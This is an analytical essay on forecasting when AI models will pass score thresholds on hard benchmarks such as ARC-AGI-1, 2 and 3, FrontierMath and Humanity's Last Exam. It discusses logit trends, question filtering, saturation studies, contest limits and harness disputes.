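When the pace doubles, the new crossing date is halfway between the date of the change and the old crossing date. A doubling today halves the wait, but one shortly before the old crossing date barely shortens it.

In this comparison, a score has to rise from 2% to 50% while the ECI record gains 15.5 points a year. One benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI-1, and the other is as flat as WeirdML:

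| What happens | Steep benchmark | Flat benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace continues | 15 months | 38 months |
| The pace doubles now | 7.5 months | 19 months |
| The pace doubles in six months | 10.5 months | 22 months |
| One jump now, worth six months of progress | 9 months | 32 months |

With nine months left, the steep benchmark's score would have to rise about 1.7 times as fast as before to close the gap. That is within METR's range for Anthropic, so the forecast could depend on whether the doubling extends to the whole industry. The flat benchmark's score would have to rise 4.2 times as fast, which is above that range, so "no" would remain more likely even with evidence of a general acceleration.

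These multiples apply only to a pace measured before the change. The pace of 15.5 points a year already includes the 2024 acceleration, so raising it by 90% would count that acceleration twice.

A jump on one benchmark makes the crossing date earlier by a fixed amount, whereas a faster general pace saves more time the longer the wait. A jump can also raise a score much faster than any plausible change of pace would. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from about 2% to about 25% within roughly two months of the benchmark's launch. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI-1, that rise would take ten months at 15.5 ECI points a year and five months at twice that pace.

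If the general pace has risen, many benchmarks should start to improve faster at about the same time, especially those that test similar skills. But a better harness or training aimed at one test may raise a single score while the ECI barely moves, so a forecaster can have good reason to expect a jump on that test but no reason to revise their forecast of the general trend.

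## How long benchmarks built to be hard have lasted

A researcher who builds a benchmark to resist current AI methods is in effect predicting that models will need something new to do well on it. The record of earlier predictions like this helps a forecaster decide how much to trust the next one.

Benchmark makers can choose tasks that today's models fail, and they can also cap costs or restrict which systems may compete. Only the caps and restrictions hold back models that arrive later, for as long as the organisers enforce them.

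### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2012) wanted questions that people find easy but that a program can't answer by checking which words often occur together.

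At a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of a set of pronoun problems similar to Winograd schemas right, when guessing would get about half. The sponsor had offered $25,000 for a program that reached 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019.

Those systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on pronoun questions. Learning patterns from text is close to the shortcut the designers meant to block. They had ruled out simple word counts, but in 2012 they couldn't test their questions on models that didn't exist yet. A forecaster could have correctly doubted that machines would have human common sense by 2019 and still been wrong about the score.

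### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Case and Danger (2026) explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks share a rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is too little data for ordinary training. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the tasks.

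The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Other entries solved different tasks, and between them the entries solved 49%. Brute-force search had therefore solved nearly half the hidden tasks within a year, although no single system could solve that many.

The record then rose slowly, reaching 33% by early 2024. That year's contest, with more than $1 million in prizes, raised it to 55.5% by November. Language models used on their own did far worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on its cheaper run.

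Whether o3's score counts as a jump depends on which earlier scores a forecaster compares it with. Language models went from 5% to 75.7% in seven months. But o3 scored only about 20 points, or 0.9 logits, higher than the best contest entry, and it used far more computing power than the contest allowed. A forecaster who followed only language models would have missed that other systems were already close to 50%.

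### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. According to Case and Danger, its designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. They also tested the puzzles on people, whose median attempt took 2.3 minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that people with no training could solve every puzzle.

In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, so low that the benchmark's makers treated it as probable noise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% that December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026.

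The rise from 3.0% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 is 5.2 logits in nine months, or about 0.58 a month. At the usual pace of general progress, 15.5 ECI points a year, the score on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI-1 would gain about 0.27 logits a month. That would explain only about half the rise, unless ARC-AGI-2 is much steeper. Training on similar puzzles and heavier spending on each task may explain some of the rest. The starting score is also uncertain, but even if it was really 5% in May, the pace would be 0.52 logits a month.

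A model passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 nine months after its launch, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1, which was the easier test. For most of those five years, companies had no models that reasoned at length before answering. Such models already existed when ARC-AGI-2 launched, so developers could improve a method they knew how to scale. How long one version of a benchmark lasted can therefore be a poor guide to how long the next will last.

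### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each problem has an answer that a program can check and that a solver is very unlikely to guess. The leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. After looking at some of the hardest ones, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years at least".

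The following month, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, which Epoch AI disclosed only around the time of the announcement. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that the higher one was false. But the rise would have been much smaller for a forecasting question that accepted only Epoch AI's own measurements.

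Tao's prediction concerned the hardest problems, while the headline score covered easier ones as well, so o3's quick rise didn't contradict it.

Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, all of them research-level. The best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set. The corrections may have contributed to the rise, but even if half of the original problems had been faulty and impossible to solve, the best score on the rest would still have risen from about 10% to nearly 100%.

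### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its questions, and the final version has 2,500 of them on subjects from classics to chemistry. The makers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best contributions. Before sending a question to human reviewers, they tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right.

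Every model scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam at launch, but the paper introducing the benchmark (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) called it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of the year.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI reported 26.6% for Deep Research, a system that browses the web and runs code. In July, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, which also used tools and was tested only on the questions without images. Without tools, the best result by the end of the year was about 41%, which Google reported for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Whether models crossed 50% in time therefore depends on whether scores achieved with tools and on only some of the questions count.

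The score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose by about 1.9 logits in ten months, or 0.19 a month, one-third of the pace on ARC-AGI-2. Many of the same companies' models produced both records, so a difference in general progress can't explain the difference in pace. Humanity's Last Exam requires specialised knowledge from many fields, and learning one answer often helps little with the next. ARC-AGI-2 requires much the same skill in every puzzle, so a model that improves at it can gain on many tasks at once.

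### Why a new benchmark starts near zero

A low launch score can come from the way the makers selected the questions. Suppose models A and B each answer 400 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, including 250 that both answer correctly. The makers discard every question that model A answers correctly, which leaves 600. Model A then scores 0%, and model B scores 25% because it answers 150 of the 600 correctly.

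The two models are equally good, but the filter makes their scores very different. A forecaster who used model A's score to estimate the distance to 25% might expect a long wait, even though an existing model already reaches it. Filtering with several models reduces the difference, since a new model will share more of its knowledge with at least one of them. But the new model still gets credit for anything that only it knows, while the models used in the filter start close to zero whatever their ability.

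Humanity's Last Exam shows how strong this selection can be. Its specialist contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. In most attempts, at least one model could evidently handle the question, even though each model scored below 10% on the finished exam. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so these figures don't give an exact success rate on the original questions.

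Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have the wrong answer on record, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 980. The filter keeps 98 sound questions, plus all 20 faulty ones if the models' answers never match the mistakes. Faulty questions then make up 17% of the test, up from 2% of the candidates, and a model that always answers correctly would score 83%. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Like the faulty coding tasks, such errors matter more for a threshold of 85% than for one of 50%.

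A filter's effect depends on the system that applies it. For WinoGrande, a larger successor to the Winograd challenge, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues used an algorithm to remove questions that a model could answer from simple word associations. The best models still scored up to 79% at launch, which was above chance but below the 94% that people scored.

A low score can also reflect a real weakness. Chollet didn't select ARC-AGI-1's tasks by trying them on language models, yet those models stayed near zero for four years. When a benchmark's makers did filter out tasks that models could solve, a forecaster can check the scores of models that weren't used for filtering, especially the next major release. If those models also score near zero, the weakness is more likely to be real. On a filtered benchmark, a quick rise to 10% or 20% after launch is weaker evidence of acceleration than the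 same rise on an unfiltered one.

### How long the low scores lasted

The table shows how long the best score on each test took to rise from below 10% to above 50%. It uses language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1, verified scores on ARC-AGI-2 and scores without tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Low score | Crossing of 50% | Months from low score | Months from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
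| ARC-AGI-1 | 5%, May 2024 | 75.7%, December 2024 | 7 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | 54.2%, December 2025 | 7 | 9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | by September 2026 | at most 14 | at most 14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | below 10%, January 2025 | not by the end of 2025 | more than 11 | more than 11 |

The Winograd challenge doesn't fit the table because guessing earns half the points. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 later rose at a similar speed. They were below 1% in March 2026, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September.

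The starting date makes a large difference for ARC-AGI-1. Language models took more than four years to reach 50% after scoring 0% in 2020, but only seven months after scoring 5% in May 2024. The last low score can only be identified in hindsight, so measuring from it makes the wait look shorter than it was for most people who could have made a forecast. For a test that has just launched, the final column is the better comparison.

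The four cases in the table are also less independent than they appear. The crossings all happened after companies began training models to reason, and all involved models from the same few companies. If that change in training caused most of the gains, the table is closer to one piece of evidence about reasoning models than to four about difficult benchmarks. It is useful evidence about a test that suits the same methods, but weaker evidence about a test that requires a new method.

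Famous benchmarks are also a selected sample. Suppose AI scores pass 50% within a year on 20 of 100 difficult tests, and 80% of those tests become well known but only 10% of the rest do. The well-known tests will then include 16 quick successes and 8 slower ones, so two-thirds of them will be quick, compared with one-fifth of all the tests. Selection can also work in the opposite direction if researchers stop discussing a test as soon as it becomes easy. A forecaster needs a list of tests chosen before anyone knew the results, and the tests in this table weren't chosen that way.

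### Sixty benchmarks compared

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* uses a larger sample of 60 text-based benchmarks. Its researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by AI developers and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. They looked for others in highly cited papers, removed any benchmarks without clear rules or enough recent results, and then added some to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. They compared the final 60 on 14 properties that might affect saturation, including age, size and who wrote the questions.

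Their measure of saturation asks whether the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth-best and n is the number of tasks, the index is:

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

SE is the expected random error in the difference between the two scores. The square root of n keeps very large tests from dominating the comparison. The index runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers call a benchmark highly saturated at 0.7 or above.

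By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, but the overall rise with age wasn't statistically significant. The share of recent benchmarks already saturated is more striking than the modest difference between new and old ones.

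The index measures how closely the top models' scores cluster, not whether they have reached 50%. On a new test with 100 tasks where the top five models score between 0.1% and 0.5%, the index is about 0.97, because the scores are almost impossible to tell apart. The study says such a cluster means that models have stalled, not that they have solved the task, but the index alone can't distinguish the two. The study also lists ARC-AGI among the tests that remain unsaturated after long exposure, although o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. A model can pass a forecaster's threshold on a benchmark while the top scores are still far apart.

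The exact count depends on the researchers' choices. They sorted benchmarks into five levels of saturation, then changed either the number of models they compared or the weight they gave to test size. The ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. But only 18% to 48% of the benchmarks stayed at the same level, although most of the others moved only one level. "Nearly half" therefore describes this sample reasonably well under one definition, but it is a poor base rate for a different threshold.

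### What the correlations can show

The study's abstract links expert curation to greater resistance to saturation. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. However, benchmarks written by crowd workers were older on average, and according to the main text, age may explain part of the difference. Even a comparison at equal age can't show that expert authorship made benchmarks last longer, because experts often write questions on harder subjects, and the subject may matter more than the author.

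Researchers could test the cause directly by asking experts and crowd workers to write questions on the same subjects at the same time, then following both sets. A reliable correlation can improve a forecast even when its cause is unknown, but this one concerns how soon the top models' scores bunch together. Specialists also wrote the questions for FrontierMath Tier 4, and the best score there still rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

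Benchmarks with hidden test data were not clearly less likely to be saturated, but the sample had only four benchmarks with private tests and 56 with public ones. Even if hiding the data halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, making them look no better than the public ones. The result is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it is too weak to show that secrecy has no effect. It also provides little evidence about whether models that do well on public tasks have memorised them.

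The study also found that larger tests were less saturated, partly because its formula takes the number of tasks into account. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 90%, the saturation index is 0.83 on a test with 100 tasks and 0.16 on one with 10,000, because the larger test distinguishes the two scores more reliably. A lower index for a larger test doesn't mean that models will take longer to reach 50% on it.

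Several other design choices made no clear difference. Tests that require written answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. When the researchers considered all the properties together, age and test size were most consistently related to saturation.

Their sample may also exclude the tests most relevant to forecasting whether a large gap will close. A developer has little reason to report a benchmark on which all its models score zero, so a test that models keep failing may never appear in five reports. Developers may also stop reporting older tests that models have mastered. The first omission raises the measured saturation rate and the second lowers it, and we can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

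### A contest with enforced limits

ARC Prize's contest on ARC-AGI-2 limits which systems can compete. Entrants submit their code to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, where it runs without internet access. ARC Prize notes that this rules out systems that call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. To win a prize, entrants must also publish their own code and methods, and anything they borrow must have an open licence. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system gets two guesses at each output and earns credit only if one matches exactly.

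The 2025 contest offered a grand prize for reaching 85% within its computing limits. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions between March and November. The best scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task. ARC Prize lists the next two teams at 16.5% and 12.6%, and the fifth at 6.5%.

Commercial models outside the contest improved much faster. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% the month after submissions closed, and Gemini 3 Deep Think almost reached 85% in February 2026. Gemini cost about $14 per task, some 70 times as much as the contest winner. These scores come from a different hidden set, but a 60-point difference is much too large for the choice of tasks to explain. The benchmark was designed to resist AI and had failed to do so against unrestricted models, but the contest's limits still kept every eligible system far below the target.

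The limits did not last long. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December, and the winning team described them in a press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian nonprofit Fields Model Initiative, placed first of 3,543 teams with a score of 91.25%. Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Four teams scored above 85%.

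The best contest score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year, or by about 0.29 logits a month. That is half the pace of the commercial record between May 2025 and February 2026. Submissions closed on 2 November, so contest systems passed 50% at most 11 months after GPT-5.2 Pro did, and passed 85% within nine months of Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6%. The limits decided the answer for a deadline at the end of 2025, but not for one a year later.

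The requirement to publish code may have shortened the delay. It excludes the strongest commercial models from a contest, but it lets the next year's entrants start from published solutions. Case and Danger built a system without neural networks that solved 13.33% of the public tasks for about $0.000035 each. They then combined it with the 2025 winner's published solution and scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. That leaderboard uses different tasks from the final ranking, so the gain over the winner's 24% is only approximate.

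A change in prizes could also have muddled a forecasting question. In 2025, an entry had to score 85% to win the grand prize. ARC-AGI-2 was in its last year in 2026, so ARC Prize guaranteed $500,000 to the top five entries regardless of score and set aside another $200,000 for the first eligible system to reach 85%. Awarding the main prize would no longer have shown that any system had reached 85%.

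Estimating how far eligible systems lag behind the unrestricted record helps in forecasting a restricted contest. On ARC-AGI-2 the lag was less than a year, but one contest isn't enough to establish what is typical. Tighter hardware limits or a ban on models trained by large companies could lengthen the lag.

Organisers can also relax a cost limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* applies the $10,000 limit to the systems it lists, but ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's result from a run that cost $26,000. A forecaster relying on a cost limit needs to know whether the question's rules include that limit or accept any result the organisers publish.

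## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: from below 1% to 62.7% in six months

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. No text explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols that might give a clue. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, every game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes finish by luck, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

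When ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, it means that people can finish every game, not that most players do. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished. On the 25 public games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's data. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on those games. A model that scores 50% is therefore roughly level with the average tester, although the hidden games are harder for both people and AI.

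### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness on these games, gives the official formula for a finished level:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the model's number of actions and h is the median number among people who finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer before each move doesn't lower a model's score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

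A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. In ARC Prize's own tests the second model would get nothing, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest score for a finished level in those tests is therefore 4%.

Later levels also carry more weight. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21, so a model that plays the first three levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 29%.

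These rules hide a lot of early progress. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions to finish the first level of a public game called ar25, while Claude Opus 4.8 needed 24. Opus 4.7 got no further and scored 0.15% for the whole game, which implies a human median of 32 actions for that level. By the same formula, finishing the level in 24 actions earns only 2.8% for the game, although that is 18 times Opus 4.7's score for reaching the same point.

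An invented model shows what happens when it gets further into the games and wastes fewer moves at the same time. Each row adds one finished level and takes away one multiple of the human number of actions:

| Levels finished out of six | Actions compared with people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 0.9% |
| 3 | 3 times as many | 3.2% |
| 4 | twice as many | 12% |
| 5 | the same | 71% |

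The score rises by 2 points, then 9, then 59. The gains are also uneven in logits, at 1.3, 1.4 and 2.9. On this test, fairly regular improvement can look like a jump on both scales.

### The rule change in April

On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the scoring standard from the second-best human player to the median one and raised the cap on each level's score. One reason it gave was that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could keep players from matching the old standard however well they played afterwards. The other was that someone who easily beat the standard on every level but one still scored below 100%, because extra efficiency on the other levels earned nothing.

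Squaring magnifies the effect of a change in the human standard. If h rises from 20 actions to 25, the level score of a model that needs 50 actions rises from 16% to 25%. But scores were so low in April that the best one rose only from 0.37% to 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games for the same day. It doesn't mention the hidden games, but if ARC Prize revised some of those too, that might explain why GPT 5.4's score fell even though the rules became more lenient.

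### The verified scores

All these scores come from the semi-private games. The last column shows how fast the record rose since the previous record, in logits per month.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Logit | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (rescored) | −5.3 | |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 | no record |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 0.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 | 1.4 |
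| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 | 1.0 |

A spring score of 0.50% on 55 games equals about a quarter of the full score for one game. A model could earn it by playing six tutorial levels perfectly and finishing no others. Each model was run only once, so the order of the models below 1% may be partly luck.

The dates also depend on when ARC Prize tested each model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appears in ARC Prize's records on 9 June without an ARC-AGI-3 score. In late July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited ARC Prize as scoring Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%. If that includes the June version, a model capable of around 20% existed a month before the official record reached 7.8%, and capability rose earlier and more suddenly than the table suggests.

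### How much of the jump rescaling removes

Measured in percentage points, the record rose 54 times as fast between late July and September as between March and June, but in logits it rose only twice as fast. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from measuring in percentage points.

Rescaling the scores to logits doesn't remove all of the acceleration. The record rose 1.1 logits in the ten weeks to 1 June and 4.7 in the next three months. Over the whole period it rose about 1.1 logits a month, nearly twice the pace on ARC-AGI-2.

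Since the score squares efficiency, a forecaster might also take its square root before converting to logits, as a useful check. This undoes the squaring exactly only for a model that finishes every level with the same efficiency. The successive records then gain 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 logits, which looks much more regular. But those gains took 68, 38, 15 and 41 days, so the score still rose several times as fast in summer as in spring. This was partly because two companies released stronger models within about two weeks of each other.

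Trend lines gave very different dates for reaching 50% depending on when someone drew them. On 1 June, a straight line through the two records in percentage points would have reached 50% in 2035. A line through the same records in logits gave mid-February 2027, still too late for a deadline at the end of 2026. On 9 July, a logit line from the launch to GPT-5.6 Sol gave 10 October, and a line through only the last two records gave 2 September, one day before ARC Prize published Astra's result. That accuracy was lucky, because the same method would have given 1 August if repeated after Opus 5.

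The July result therefore provided most of the information. Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter commentary, that anyone who extended the trend line would expect saturation by the end of the year. He presented this extrapolation as the kind of thing AI enthusiasts do with charts, but it turned out to be a good forecast.

### Changes in how models took the test

The scores also reflect changes in testing. With the original prompt, models from OpenAI and Google usually replied with only their next action, so they carried no notes forward to the next turn. In June, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to state that the model's reply would remain available to it. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 times as high as GPT-5.5, but only GPT-5.6 Sol had the rewritten prompt. The Claude models already wrote out their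 thoughts with the original prompt, so the change matters less for comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8.

The larger dispute is about memory. At launch, ARC Prize excluded special harnesses from the official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it. Its main evidence was the harness that had taken Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. That harness, built by researchers at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its own history of moves.

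The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar. But the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names three games that researchers built the harnesses for, and neither game is among them. So the harness apparently worked on one new game and failed on another. This is good evidence that a harness's score on a few games can be misleading, but not that harnesses never help on new ones.

In late July, OpenAI argued that the official harness was holding models back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long history. It uses both settings in its own products.

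OpenAI reported that these settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one-sixth as many output tokens. The official score of 7.8% is for the semi-private games, so the fivefold difference between 7.8% and 38.3% reflects both an easier set of games and a better harness.

The same mistake affects comparisons between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which is a score on the semi-private games. If the settings had helped GPT-5.6 Sol as much on those games, it would have scored about 22% (if its score rose by the same factor) or 25% (if it rose by the same number of logits). Both are below Opus 5's score, and Opus 5 might also have gained from similar settings.

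Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He told The Decoder that general settings are fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought that reporting the settings and the cost was enough. He distinguished general memory from a strategy written for particular games, while the launch policy had excluded both.

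By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize published Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
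|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra passed 50% with either harness, so the dispute doesn't affect a question about that threshold, but it would decide a question about 85%. Effort mattered too, because the best score would have stayed below 50% if Astra had been run only on the Standard harness at medium effort. The Standard run cost $48,090 at medium effort but $26,098 at maximum, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions with more effort.

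Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers. This is a good reason not to rank companies by adapter scores, but a weaker reason to ignore those scores when the question is whether any AI system can play the games.

The official record without the adapter rose by 3.0 logits in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Keeping reasoning and condensing the history added 1.4 logits for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and 3.7 for Astra on the hidden ones, though logits are unreliable so close to 100%. So better memory had roughly as large an effect as better models, and it helped the stronger model more.

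### Better reasoning or practice on similar games

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the model's lead to strong logical reasoning. Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at high effort, so its best score may be higher than 30.2%. During the games, Opus 5 rewrote the puzzles in algebraic notation. Astra later went further, turning game rules into logical statements and inventing a shorthand to track them.

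The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could also have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones, since it developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

Witness, a private test built by Guanghan Ning that also uses interactive puzzle games, offers some independent evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on this kind of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

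Training on lookalike games would make the score weaker evidence of general intelligence. It is also a reason to forecast a faster rise in the score, because companies can make such games as soon as a benchmark's format is public.

### Warning signs in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, gives the most detailed public evidence of why models were failing. The team studied 160 recorded runs and the models' written reasoning. They used AI tools to compare the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

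It found three common kinds of failure. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth move that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but never worked out that it should aim the container and copy a pattern. Models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. The third failure was finishing a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed one first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, and the same belief ruined its attempt at the second level.

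Opus 4.7 failed by settling on a theory quickly and sticking with it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often generated the right idea but kept generating others and never turned the right one into a plan.

The analysis contained some evidence that the scores understated what the models could do. The models were already discovering many of the pieces of a solution, but a score that multiplies progress through a game by squared efficiency gives almost no credit for separate pieces. The analysis didn't show when a model would put them together, and someone could just as reasonably have read the failures as signs of a deep weakness that would last for years.

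It may also have attributed a fault in the test to the models. GPT-5.5 kept starting over, as you would expect if a player lost its reasoning after every move, and OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine the harness. Missing memory is a less natural explanation for Opus 4.7's tendency to stick to its theories. ARC Prize also had to use a special mode to get explanations from GPT-5.5, so those runs didn't exactly match the scored ones.

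Other signs were easier to interpret. On 15 May, ARC Prize's own run scored 5.2% on the public games with a harness that provided memory and code tools, according to its *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. The public games are easier, but no verified score had reached 1% by then. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's notes on Opus 4.8 showed clear gains on individual games. In dc22, Opus 4.8 finished three levels, while Opus 4.7 had used 295 actions without identifying the object it controlled.

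Even earlier, in the summer of 2025, a small neural network won a preview contest by scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which actions would change the picture. ARC Prize used the preview to guide the final design, so the score isn't comparable with later ones, but the result showed that systems other than language models could make progress on games of this type.

A forecaster who followed all this in early June had good reason to expect faster progress than the official scores suggested, but could not derive a date from the evidence. High scores on the public games could also mislead. At launch, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. On 25 August, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported a perfect score for an agent that used GPT-5.6, but the model's verified score on hidden games was 7.8%.

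### Results since September

ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores after Astra's:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The list doesn't name a harness. Its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches Astra's adapter result, so the later scores may also come from adapters. Comparing them with 62.7% could make progress since September look faster than it was.

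These results suggest that crossing 50% didn't depend on one unusual model. If OpenAI had held Astra back until 2027, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would still have crossed 50% less than four weeks after Astra actually did, provided the question accepted whichever harness it used. By mid-November, three companies had models above 97%. But all three had the same months to study the public games and used similar training methods, so their successes aren't independent.

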